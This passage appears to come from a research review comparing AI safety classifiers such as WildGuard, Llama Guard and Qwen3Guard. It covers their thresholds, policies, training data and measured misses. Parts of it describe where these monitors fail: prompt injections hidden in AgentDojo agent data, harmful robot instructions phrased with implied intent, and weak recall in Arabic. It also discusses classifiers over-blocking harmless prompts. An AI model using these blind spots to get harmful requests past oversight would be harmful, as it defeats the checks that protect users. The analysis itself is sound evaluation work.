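Annotators can also depart from the policy they are supposed to apply. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) studied this at Reddit, where both authors work. In a trial that had no effect on the site, a model decided whether to approve or remove content, and the paper compares its decisions with those of human moderators. A miss here means the model approved something the moderators had removed.

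They then gave a second language model the content, the written rules of the site and the community, and the first model's decision. This auditor had to cite a rule and then judge whether the decision followed from the rules. A decision counted as defensible if a rule clearly authorised it, or if the rules were ambiguous and could reasonably support it. By this standard, 79.8% of the misses were defensible in a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities. In a second sample with more contested cases, the figure was 80.6%.

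Corrections of this size would change how permissive a classifier looks. If a classifier had a measured recall of 60% and four fifths of its misses no longer counted as unsafe, its recall would rise to 88%. But a fair correction would review the items the classifier flagged as well as those it missed.

The 80% may also be a high estimate. The rules mostly prohibit things, so an approval is defensible unless the content clearly breaks a rule, while a removal needs a rule that supports it. The auditor is a language model, and humans checked its verdicts in only 30 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.66. O'Herlihy and Català also give 80.6% as the defensible share of all 6,760 disagreements in the second sample, so it is unclear whether the figure refers to misses alone. The rules were for online communities, so the share could be quite different for chatbot prompts.

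A second experiment depends less on the moderators' labels. The auditor judged 37,286 decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, against three versions of the same rules. When given only the rule headings, it judged that 18.2% of the decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. For removals alone, the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. A vague policy therefore leaves more items on which a strict and a permissive classifier can both be right. If a test set gives each of those items a single label, it will count one of the two classifiers as wrong.

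### Other languages

WildGuard is one of the stricter classifiers in English, but it misses most toxic prompts in some other languages. The Qwen Team tested classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless prompts, and reported these F1 scores:

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Average of 30 further languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
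| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, version 2 | 95.4 | 77.4 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 91.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 84.8 | 79.8 |

F1 limits the possible values of recall without fixing an exact one. To reach an F1 of 93.9 in English, WildGuard must have caught at least 88% of the toxic prompts. With an F1 of 17.3 in Arabic, it can have correctly flagged at most 9.5% of all the prompts in the set, so if at least half of them are toxic, it caught less than a fifth of the toxic ones. ShieldGemma must have caught at least 34% of the toxic Arabic prompts. The order of the two classifiers in English therefore very probably reverses in Arabic.

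Llama Guard 3 scores about as low in other languages as it does in English. PolyGuard loses only 6 points between English and Arabic. So among the classifiers that resemble WildGuard in English, some keep most of their score in other languages and others do not, and English results can't be used to tell which will.

WildGuard may fail to recognise toxicity in Arabic, or it may still score toxic prompts higher than harmless ones, but too low to reach its threshold. These results do not show which. In the second case, a lower threshold for Arabic would recover much of the loss.

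A second test, on chatbots' answers, shows the same reversal with smaller differences. WildGuard has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 in English (74.5 against 69.7) but a lower one in Arabic (44.4 against 62.6). PolyGuard's score barely changes, from 77.7 in English to 77.2 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4's score drops by 20 points on this test, although it is higher in Arabic than in English on the RTP-LX prompts. A classifier's weakness in a language can therefore also depend on the type of text.

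A classifier may score poorly in another language because of its policy rather than the language. When the Qwen Team translated the prompts of WildGuardTest into Chinese, WildGuard's F1 fell only from 88.9 to 82.0, Llama Guard 3's from 76.4 to 70.3 and ShieldGemma 9B's from 54.2 to 49.2, and their order did not change. On the team's own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, WildGuard's F1 was 17.8, which means it caught at most 16% of the 862 prompts that the team labelled harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for false political claims, and the other classifiers may have marked these prompts safe because their policies do not prohibit them.

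### Agents and robots

Developers also use safety classifiers to check what an AI agent is about to do. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two small sets of agent actions. The first contained 60 tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, some of which violated a policy on privacy, spending or access. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls.

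The second set came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. It had 35 of these instructions and 97 ordinary user requests. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the instructions and 10% of the requests. Its false-alarm rate was almost the same as on the first set, so a more permissive leaning cannot explain the lower recall. By the recognition formula, d' falls from about 2.4 to 1.4.

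The test had only 35 instructions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. Llama Guard also received only the text of each instruction, not its source, which can determine whether the instruction is harmful. An instruction to transfer money may be harmless from the account's owner and harmful from a stranger. Ray concludes that categories written for harmful content transfer only partly to violations by agents.

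The wording of a request also matters. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, kept a robot's task the same and varied the reason given for it. In the implied version of a request to turn on a stove, the speaker mentions that the cat always jumps onto the stove and should learn that it isn't her spot. In the direct version, the speaker says the hot surface will burn her paws, and in the blunt version, that burning them is the purpose. A control version gives a harmless reason. There were 51 such reasons across five kitchen tasks.

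Karne and Balaji set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. They then reset the thresholds so that each classifier flagged one of 71 harmless robot instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions flagged with the chat threshold and then with the robot threshold.

| Classifier | Implied harm | Direct statement | Blunt statement |
|---|---|---|---|
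| Llama Guard 3 | 6 → 27 | 33 → 84 | 92 → 98 |
| WildGuard | 0 → 33 | 0 → 53 | 98 → 100 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 → 4 | 2 → 14 | 94 → 100 |

With the chat thresholds, Llama Guard 3 catches a third of the direct statements and WildGuard catches none, though WildGuard flags more than Llama Guard in most English tests. Two human annotators saw harmful intent in 96% of the direct statements they labelled, 82% of the implied ones and 10% of the controls. Most of the classifiers' misses are therefore real failures rather than the result of ambiguous labels, although the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56).

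Resetting the threshold shows how much of this comes from where the threshold was set rather than from how well the classifiers recognize harm. All three score direct statements above harmless controls at least 98% of the time, so they can tell the two apart, and the chat threshold was too high for this kind of text. For implied harm, the figure is 95% for WildGuard, 84% for Llama Guard 3 and 74% for Qwen3Guard, or 96% for Qwen3Guard if its "controversial" label counts as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 therefore misses implied harm partly because it recognizes it less well.

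The ranking of the classifiers also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. With thresholds that flagged about 10% of the harmless robot instructions, the robot completed the task without a flag in 13% of the implied-harm runs with WildGuard, 33% with Qwen3Guard and 62% with Llama Guard 3. With thresholds that flagged about 1%, the figures were 58%, 90% and 75%. The thresholds are based on a handful of harmless instructions, and the intervals at the 1% setting are wide (25% to 75% for WildGuard and 55% to 87% for Llama Guard 3), so the order of these two at that setting is uncertain.

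A written policy did not remove the problem. Karne and Balaji tested the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard with two policies, one modelled on Llama Guard's and the other on WildGuard's, again with a threshold set on chat. Under either policy, it flagged at most one of the 51 implied reasons and none of the direct ones, but it flagged 88% of the blunt ones under the first policy and 76% under the second.

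False alarms can change just as sharply with the type of text. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 300 safe household tasks for a simulated robot to test a version of Llama Guard 3 that also accepts images. The classifier flagged 2.7% of the tasks when given only the text of the instruction, but about eight times as many (21.7%) when given the text of the plan that the robot's language model wrote for the same tasks. One possible reason is that a plan lists small actions and omits the harmless purpose that the instruction makes clear.

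### Which orderings survive

On English text, WildGuard is stricter than ShieldGemma in nearly every comparison. It has the lower c at each of the toxicity cutoffs above, and the scores on Aegis and OpenAI's set also suggest that it is stricter. HarmBench tests a different kind of content, direct requests for harmful help. If every HarmBench prompt is unsafe, as Harsh and colleagues treat them, the Qwen Team's F1 scores convert exactly into recall, which is about 98% for WildGuard and 43% for ShieldGemma 9B. This ordering does not hold in Arabic, so it applies only to English.

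WildGuard is also stricter than Llama Guard on English web text and on messages between users, but the difference disappears on requests that state a harmful aim openly. Llama Guard 3 catches 98% of the HarmBench prompts as well, and Llama Guard 4 catches about 95%, although both versions look very permissive on offensive language.

Whether ShieldGemma or Llama Guard 4 is more permissive depends on the kind of content, which helps explain why earlier comparisons of the two disagreed. On the toxic web text in Harsh and colleagues' collection, ShieldGemma 2B catches 38% and Llama Guard 4 catches 22%. But on the 257 requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, ShieldGemma catches about 86% and Llama Guard 4 about 93%.

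The ranking of classifiers with similar overall strictness also changes from one category to the next. WildGuard catches more of the harassment in the collection than Granite Guardian does (70% against 54%) but less of the profanity (56% against 83%).

Qwen3Guard is the strictest of the seven on the whole collection but has the lowest recall on StrongREJECT. It catches 55% of those 154 requests, while WildGuard, Nemotron and Granite Guardian catch all of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the most permissive overall, catches 83%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But Qwen3Guard catches every HarmBench request in the same study, and the two sets contain similar material, so its low score could plausibly come from a fault in how the study ran the model or read its output rather than a real weakness. Harsh and colleagues attribute the result to "dataset-specific biases" and do not investigate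 it further.

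## How the written policy and its borderline cases set the position

Two classifiers that recognise harm equally well can still differ in strictness, because the policy determines which label is correct. Policies differ in the subjects they cover and in how they treat borderline content. Categories missing from its policy explain part of Llama Guard 4's low recall, but changing how a policy treats borderline content can move a single classifier across most of the range between the strictest and the most permissive models.

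### What the policies cover

The first Llama Guard had six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 4 has 14, which follow a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They include hate and sexual content but not profanity or general harassment. ShieldGemma has four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech, and sexually explicit material. It checks one policy at a time, so an operator who wants all four has to run it four times on each text.

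*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's much longer list of 23 categories. Twelve are core categories such as violence, threats, harassment and profanity. Another nine, including malware, unauthorized advice and "Immoral/Unethical", came from comments that annotators wrote when no core category fitted. The last two are "Other" and "Needs Caution", which is for text whose safety is unclear. The Nemotron classifier in Harsh and colleagues' comparison was trained on a later dataset, described in *CultureGuard* (2025), that uses NVIDIA's existing taxonomy.

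Qwen3Guard's policy has nine categories for prompts. None is specifically about profanity, but "Unethical Acts" covers offensive language and insults, along with anything else that is legal but considered unethical.

The correct label for "Holy shit, I passed my driving test!" depends on the policy. The message is safe under both versions of Llama Guard, which have no category for it, and under all four of ShieldGemma's policies, because it attacks no one and is neither sexual nor dangerous. It is unsafe under NVIDIA's policy, whose profanity category includes swear words that have no target and express no intention to act. Qwen3Guard could reasonably give it any of its three labels, depending on whether a friendly swear word counts as offensive language. A test set that labels the message unsafe would therefore record a miss for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma even if both had applied their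 policies perfectly.

Categories with similar names can also differ in breadth. NVIDIA's category for sexual content explicitly permits sex education and advice on sexual health, while Qwen3Guard's covers any sexual reference to individuals and lists no such exceptions. NVIDIA's category for regulated substances includes alcohol and tobacco and prohibits helping people consume them, so a literal reading would prohibit recommending a wine to go with fish.

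### How much of Llama Guard 4's low recall comes from missing categories

If Llama Guard 4's recall were low mainly because its policy lacks some categories, it should be high on the subjects the policy covers and low on the others. Harsh and colleagues report recall by category, shown here as percentages for the same seven classifiers.

| Classifier | Violence | Self-harm | Health | Hate | Sexual | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
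|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 98 | 98 | 82 | 89 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 73 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 96 | 93 | 74 | 71 | 83 | 76 | 85 | 61 |
| WildGuard 7B | 97 | 96 | 78 | 81 | 73 | 70 | 56 | 58 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 90 | 93 | 68 | 76 | 77 | 54 | 83 | 52 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 70 | 96 | 55 | 65 | 64 | 17 | 14 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81 | 82 | 57 | 33 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 21 |
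| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 37 | 61 | 22 | 34 | 27 | 23 | 9 | 11 |

Some of the table fits this explanation. Llama Guard 4 catches 81% of the violence but only 12% of the profanity, for which it has no category. Nemotron, whose policy names profanity, catches 85% of it, the highest share of the seven. WildGuard is about as strict as Nemotron overall but catches only 56% of the profanity.

Llama Guard 4's results on hate and sexual content do not match its written policy, which covers both. The model catches only 33% of the hate speech and 30% of the sexual content. It trails Qwen3Guard by 56 and 59 points in these categories, close to the gaps in harassment (59 points) and profanity (64 points).

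The overall figures give a rough estimate of how much the missing categories matter. Harsh and colleagues do not publish the number of unsafe texts in each category, but a classifier's overall recall is the average of its category recalls, weighted by those numbers, so the weights can be estimated from the results of all 14 classifiers. By this estimate, about 23% of the unsafe texts are harassment, 18% hate speech, 18% threats, 17% sexual content, 15% violence and 7% profanity. These shares reproduce every classifier's overall recall to within about half a percentage point.

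With these weights, the 44-point gap in recall between Nemotron and Llama Guard 4 divides as follows:

- Harassment and profanity account for about 18 points.
- Hate speech and sexual content account for about 16 points.
- Threats account for about 7 points.
- Violence, health and self-harm together account for about 3 points.

Missing categories could then explain about two fifths of the gap, or nearly three fifths if threats also fall outside Llama Guard 4's policy. Both figures are probably too high. Llama Guard 4 misses most of the hate speech its policy covers, so it would probably miss a lot of harassment even if its policy had a category for it.

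Poor labels are another possible reason for the low recall on hate and sexual content. Many of these texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, where the automatic label depends partly on a continuation that the classifiers never saw. But the low recall also appears in the other sources. They supply 11,810 unsafe texts, about 7,500 of them on violence, health or self-harm. The remaining 4,300 or so should be mostly sexual content and hate speech. The published recalls imply that Llama Guard 4 caught about 38% of these remaining texts and WildGuard about 90%.

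Most of those texts come from BeaverTails, which the Qwen Team uses to test chatbots' answers. Harsh and colleagues gave the classifiers only the prompts, so some of the missed items may be harmless questions that had received harmful answers. This may explain part of the 52-point difference between the two classifiers. The rest must come from narrower definitions of hate and sexual content, a stronger tendency to choose "safe", or weaker recognition. The results cannot separate these causes because the paper gives no false-alarm rates by category.

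ShieldGemma's results are also hard to explain by missing categories. It has a policy on harassment and none on profanity, but it catches 17% of harassment and 14% of profanity. Harsh and colleagues do not say which of its policies they used, so they may have run it without the one on harassment.

Llama Guard 4 does worst on profanity, which should be the easiest category for a keyword filter. This counts against the suggestion by Harsh and colleagues that it relies on keywords instead of meaning. They point to its missing 19% of explicit harm and 83% of implicit harm, but the first figure matches its average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second matches its average for threats, harassment and profanity. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier in the same comparison, behaves much more like a keyword filter, catching 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment but only 19%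 of the violence.

### Category names matter less than labels

A policy can affect a classifier in two ways. Annotators use it to decide which training examples are unsafe, and the classifier receives it as part of its input. Ghosh and colleagues tested the second effect by training versions of one model on the same texts with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version received 14 category names (the 12 core categories, "Needs Caution" and "Other"), and another received all 23.

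With the longer list, F1 rose from 0.816 to 0.833 on WildGuardTest prompts and from 0.789 to 0.847 on XSTest answers, but fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on OpenAI's moderation set. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a more detailed taxonomy helps the model separate safe from unsafe text. The longer list could also have made the model stricter, since OpenAI's set has permissive labels and stricter classifiers tend to score lower on it. F1 alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

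In either case the effect was small, and it did not last once Ghosh and colleagues added examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests to the training data. The average F1 over four tests was then 0.813 with the short list and 0.808 with the long one. Full definitions of what each core category prohibits and permits gave no consistent advantage over the names alone. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model had already learned what a name like "Violence" refers to.

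The treatment of "Needs Caution" in the same work shows how the written list can mislead. The prompt lists it as an unsafe category, but Ghosh and colleagues relabeled these examples "safe" for training. They call the resulting model permissive and leave a stricter version to future work. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated examples. Counting these as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share from 52% to 65% without changing the category list.

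### One dataset, two treatments of ambiguous text

NVIDIA had compared the two treatments a year earlier. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced the label "Needs Caution" so that annotators would not have to call ambiguous text unsafe. The instructions give the example of a user who writes, in effect, "Of course you want to hurt me!" Without more context, an annotator cannot tell whether this is a joke, an accusation or a sign of distress. About 13% of the dataset's annotations have this label.

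Ghosh and colleagues then trained two classifiers from the original Llama Guard on 11,000 examples. The Defensive version was trained to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the Permissive version to treat it as safe. The starting model, texts and training settings were the same, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on borderline labels.

The table shows F1 and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC covers all thresholds, so it measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe texts above safe ones.

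| Test set | AUPRC, Defensive | AUPRC, Permissive | F1, Defensive | F1, Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two versions rank texts almost equally well on all three sets, but their F1 scores differ by 4 to 9 points. The borderline labels evidently changed where the classifier divides safe from unsafe text but barely affected its ability to tell them apart. The paper gives no recall or false-alarm rates for the two versions, so we cannot calculate how far the criterion, c, moved.

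The result on Aegis needs some caution because the paper does not explain how the 148 ambiguous items in the test set were scored, alongside 639 unsafe and 412 safe items. If the ambiguous items counted as unsafe, the scoring itself favored the Defensive version. This problem does not affect the other two sets, which come from outside NVIDIA and have their own labels.

The choice between the Defensive and Permissive versions made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests. Of the 100 such requests in SimpleSafetyTests, the Defensive version caught all and the Permissive version caught 98. The original Llama Guard caught 87. Among outside tests, the two versions differed most on OpenAI's set, which Ghosh and colleagues say contains many borderline texts.

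The better choice depends on the product. Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a gaming chat assistant, whose users would probably accept more dark humour than users of a business product.

### Moving Qwen3Guard with one label

An operator can make the same choice with Qwen3Guard after training, by counting its "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The developers created the label from texts on which a stricter and a more permissive version of the classifier disagreed.

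When Harsh and colleagues switched the 4-billion-parameter model from strict to loose mode, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8% and precision rose from 68.8% to 89.1%. The false-alarm rate, calculated as before, fell from 46% to 6.9%.

| Treatment of "controversial" | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (strict mode) | 0.84 | 0.46 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Safe (loose mode) | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1.40 | +0.78 |

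The classifier's criterion (c) moves by 1.23, about four fifths of the range between the strictest and the most permissive of the seven classifiers. In loose mode, its c lies between those of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, and its rank by recall among all 14 classifiers falls from first to tenth. A comparison that reports only one mode therefore partly reflects which mode the evaluators chose.

In loose mode, Qwen3Guard catches a slightly larger share of unsafe texts than ShieldGemma (47% against 45%) and flags a smaller share of safe ones (7% against 12%). It flags about the same share of safe texts as gpt-oss-safeguard but catches nearly twice as many unsafe ones. An operator who wants few false alarms on this kind of text would do better with loose mode than with either of these permissive classifiers.

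Qwen3Guard's d', a measure of how well it recognises harm, is 1.40 in loose mode and 1.09 in strict mode. This difference is more likely to come from a limitation of d', which can favour permissive settings, than from better recognition. The two modes would lie on a single trade-off curve if its slope on the z-scale were about 0.78, which is within the range that Cacioli measured for language models. This estimate assumes that the three labels are steps on one scale of evidence. The results support this, since 89% of the texts that Qwen3Guard calls unsafe are labelled unsafe in the collection, compared with 53% of those it calls controversial and 26% of those it calls safe.

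About 30,200 of the 79,331 texts (38%) received the controversial label. Of these, 53% count as unsafe, close to the 55% in the whole collection, so in this test the label gives almost no information about whether a text counts as unsafe. The shift between modes is probably larger here than in ordinary traffic because so many of the texts have toxicity scores near the cutoff.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both modes on more typical material, and the table shows those for the 8-billion-parameter model. RTP-LX is the multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts from the earlier comparison of languages.

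| Test of prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| RTP-LX, English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

As with NVIDIA's two classifiers, the mode has little effect on openly harmful requests. If every HarmBench prompt is counted as unsafe, recall falls only from 100% to about 97% in loose mode. On the other sets, which mode scores better again depends on whether the annotators labeled borderline prompts safe or unsafe.

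Loose mode lowers F1 by 17 points on the English prompts in RTP-LX and by 45 points on the Arabic ones, probably because the model labels many more toxic Arabic prompts than English ones as controversial. An operator who chooses loose mode after testing it in English could therefore get a far more permissive classifier in Arabic.

The Qwen3Guard report's headline averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scores higher on each test set. The 8B model averages 90.0 this way on the seven English prompt sets, ahead of PolyGuard at 87.0 and WildGuard at 85.8. With one mode throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below PolyGuard. The 90.0 average is realistic only for an operator who knows in advance which mode suits their policy.

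The Qwen Team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the controversial label. It scored 70.2 on OpenAI's set and 86.1 on Aegis. The three-label version of the same size scored 67.9 and 90.9 in strict mode, and 80.2 and 75.3 in loose mode. The two-label version therefore behaved much more like strict mode. Developers who use two labels still decide where borderline content goes, but the operator cannot reverse that decision by reinterpreting a label.

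### Two approaches to doubtful prompts

Test sets may disagree about doubtful prompts because some label them safe and rely on the chatbot to respond well, while others label them unsafe even though the answer might have been harmless. The Qwen Team calls the first approach "trust-but-verify" and the second "prevent-at-source".

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Under trust-but-verify, the question reaches the chatbot, which will probably give ordinary safety advice, and a second check can examine the answer. Under prevent-at-source, the system might block the question in case the user wants to make a toxic gas, and a parent storing cleaning products would get no answer. Trust-but-verify needs a reliable chatbot or a good check on its answers. Prevent-at-source blocks more questions that trust-but-verify would count as false alarms.

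The scores of the 8B model's two modes somewhat support the idea that these approaches make labels differ more between test sets for prompts than for answers. On the test set from *AEGIS2.0*, the modes differ by 3.6 points on prompts and 0.3 on answers. On WildGuardTest, they differ by 3.3 points on prompts and 1.6 on answers. The treatment of borderline content therefore matters more for prompts in both sets, although the scores do not show why the annotators chose their labels.

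Qwen3Guard's policy defines violations more broadly for prompts than for answers. A prompt violates the policy if it raises a potentially harmful topic or is meant to elicit an unsafe response, while an answer has to provide harmful information or advice. The policy also has a prompt-only category for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions.

*AEGIS2.0* uses a strong form of prevent-at-source. Annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and if they considered it unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues also labelled the prompt unsafe, reasoning that it must either be harmful itself or be capable of drawing a harmful answer from a chatbot. Under this rule, the question about buying a tiger, which Inan and colleagues labelled safe, would count as unsafe because of the chatbot's answer.

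The rule makes a prompt's label depend on the chatbot that answered it. Ghosh and colleagues used Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. A more careful chatbot would have answered some of the same prompts harmlessly, and those prompts could then have counted as safe. For an operator with such a chatbot, a classifier trained on these labels may therefore block prompts the chatbot could have handled safely.

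## How the training examples set the position

A developer can make a classifier more permissive by adding safe examples to its training data, without changing the policy or any existing labels. How much more permissive it becomes depends on how many examples the developer adds and how closely they resemble the unsafe ones.

### The ratio of safe to unsafe examples

During training, a classifier learns what unsafe text looks like and also how common it is. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates the two. It is simplest in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe". For an ideal classifier and a text x:

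log-odds of "unsafe" given x = ln [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] + ln (U / S)

U and S are the numbers of unsafe and safe training examples. The fraction in square brackets compares how often texts like x occur among the unsafe and safe examples. The term ln (U / S) is the same for every text. If a developer doubles S by adding safe examples of the same kind, the fraction does not change, but the log-odds of every text fall by ln 2, or about 0.69.

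Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a prompt a 60% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the number of safe examples halves those odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%, so a system that flags at 50% now passes the prompt. A blatant request that scored 95% falls only to about 90% and is still flagged. Only prompts that used to score between 50% and 67% change label.

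If the scores also follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the criterion c rises by 0.69 divided by d'. For a classifier with a d' of 1.53, like the invented classifiers A and B, recall falls from 78% to 62% and the false-alarm rate from 22% to 11%. With a d' of 3, recall falls only from 93% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 4%. The ratio therefore has a larger effect on classifiers that separate the two groups poorly.

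Real classifiers only approximate this, because they start from a language model with existing tendencies and the probabilities they output are often wrong. But in preliminary experiments for Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team saw a change in the predicted direction. A model trained on a set with double the proportion of safe examples was more permissive than one trained on a balanced set, and labelled some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe. The team gives no error rates for this experiment, so we cannot compare the size of the effect with the formula's prediction.

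### How Qwen3Guard got its third label

The Qwen Team had few training examples that people or models had labelled "controversial", so it used the effect of the ratio to find more:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other loose.
3. Let both models label B. Where they agree, keep their verdict, and where they conflict, label the item "controversial".
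4. Train another pair of models on B and use them to label A in the same way.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the labels it saw in training. If both models had trained on an item, they would often agree on it even if it was borderline.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on which ratio of safe to unsafe examples produces the strict model. It gives the strict model extra safe examples and the loose model extra unsafe ones, but describes the strict model as tending to answer "unsafe". The formula and the team's own experiment both imply that extra unsafe examples make a model stricter, so the report probably swapped the two descriptions by mistake. The controversial labels would be the same either way, because they depend only on whether the two models disagree.

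The ratios of unsafe to safe examples also determine how much content receives the "controversial" label. The team chose them by testing on a validation set and did not publish them. Suppose the strict model was trained on two unsafe examples for every safe one, and the loose model on the reverse. If both were ideal classifiers, the strict model would flag content that a model trained on equal numbers of each rates as more than 33% likely to be unsafe, and the loose model would flag only content rated above 67%. Content between those thresholds would be labeled controversial. With ratios of three to one, that band would widen to between 25% and 75%.

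"Controversial" in this procedure means that the models were uncertain. A text may score near 50% because reasonable policies would classify it differently, or because the model was trained on few texts like it. The second reason could explain why Qwen3Guard's loose mode scores so low on toxic Arabic prompts, which are probably no more debatable than English ones.

The table compares the F1 scores of the two-label and three-label versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. The averages are calculated from the published scores. "Reasoning traces" is the team's own test set of output from reasoning models.

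| Test | Without the label | With it, strict mode | With it, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average of seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Answers, average of seven sets | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |
| Reasoning traces | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |

An operator who keeps to one mode gains nothing over the two-label model on prompts. On answers, strict mode gains about one point on average, mostly from the reasoning traces. The team instead emphasises that the better of the two modes beats the two-label model on most sets.

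### An experiment that reports both kinds of error

F1 hides whether a change in training data reduced misses or false alarms. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, report both. They work at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom and trained Llama Guard 3 further on Taiwanese chatbot prompts and forum posts, using three versions of the training data. The test had 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

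| Training data | Examples | Unsafe share | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama Guard 3) | – | – | 58 | 14 |
| Natural mix | 16,267 | 7% | 8 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, without generated examples | 1,078 | 50% | 3 | 9 |

The natural mix and the larger balanced set each contain about 1,170 unsafe examples, but the natural mix has roughly 13,900 more safe ones. As the formula predicts, the model trained on the natural mix is more permissive, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The formula puts the rise in c at about 0.6, while the rise estimated from the counts is about 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.2. The counts are therefore consistent with the prediction but too small to confirm it.

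The last two rows cover a different change, adding generated unsafe prompts to the training set. Chu and colleagues used an uncensored language model to turn safe prompts into unsafe ones, and human reviewers kept 633. The model trained with these prompts had fewer false alarms and slightly more misses. Chu and colleagues attribute this to better coverage of the boundary, but that model's training set also had twice as many safe examples, and the two models differ by only a few errors.

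All three training sets reduced both misses and false alarms compared with the original model. On the natural mix, d' rose from about 2.1 to 4.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning local material, including slang and the rhetorical questions common on Taiwanese forums. The model's F1 on ToxicChat, which is not Taiwanese, also rose from the 0.538 the Qwen Team reported for the original to 0.645.

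This test was easy because it contained few borderline prompts. Chu and colleagues drew the safe prompts from texts that automatic filters had scored as low in toxicity. They also left out about a fifth of the forum posts they sent to annotators, because the annotators were unsure or the posts fell outside the criteria. Changing the ratio affects few classifications when few prompts are borderline, so the effect could be much larger in ordinary traffic.

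### Which safe examples matter

Doubling the safe examples lowers every score equally only if the new examples resemble the old ones. Examples chosen because they contain a particular word can greatly change the scores of prompts with that word while barely affecting scores overall. Suppose "accelerant" appears in 90 unsafe prompts and 10 safe ones in a balanced training set of 100,000. Based on that word alone, the odds are nine to one that a prompt is unsafe. If the developer adds 80 safe prompts about fire investigation that contain the word, the odds become even, and the classifier has to rely on the rest of the prompt. The overall ratio of safe to unsafe prompts changes by less than 0.2%. Adding 80 safe prompts about cooking instead would leave the odds for "accelerant" at nine to one.

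Developers write safe and unsafe examples in pairs. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not associate "make" with danger. This pair doesn't stop the model from treating every mention of a bomb as unsafe. Preventing that requires a safe prompt that keeps the word "bomb" but changes the purpose, such as one asking how police dispose of an old bomb.

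Paired examples of this kind can greatly reduce false alarms, though recall usually falls somewhat. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested them on a chat model that learns when to refuse. Adding harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. If a refusal counts as a flag, d' rises from about 1.8 to 2.9 and c from −0.5 to +0.3, so the model became better at telling the prompts apart and more permissive. Changing only the ratio of harmful to harmless examples would have moved c but not d'.

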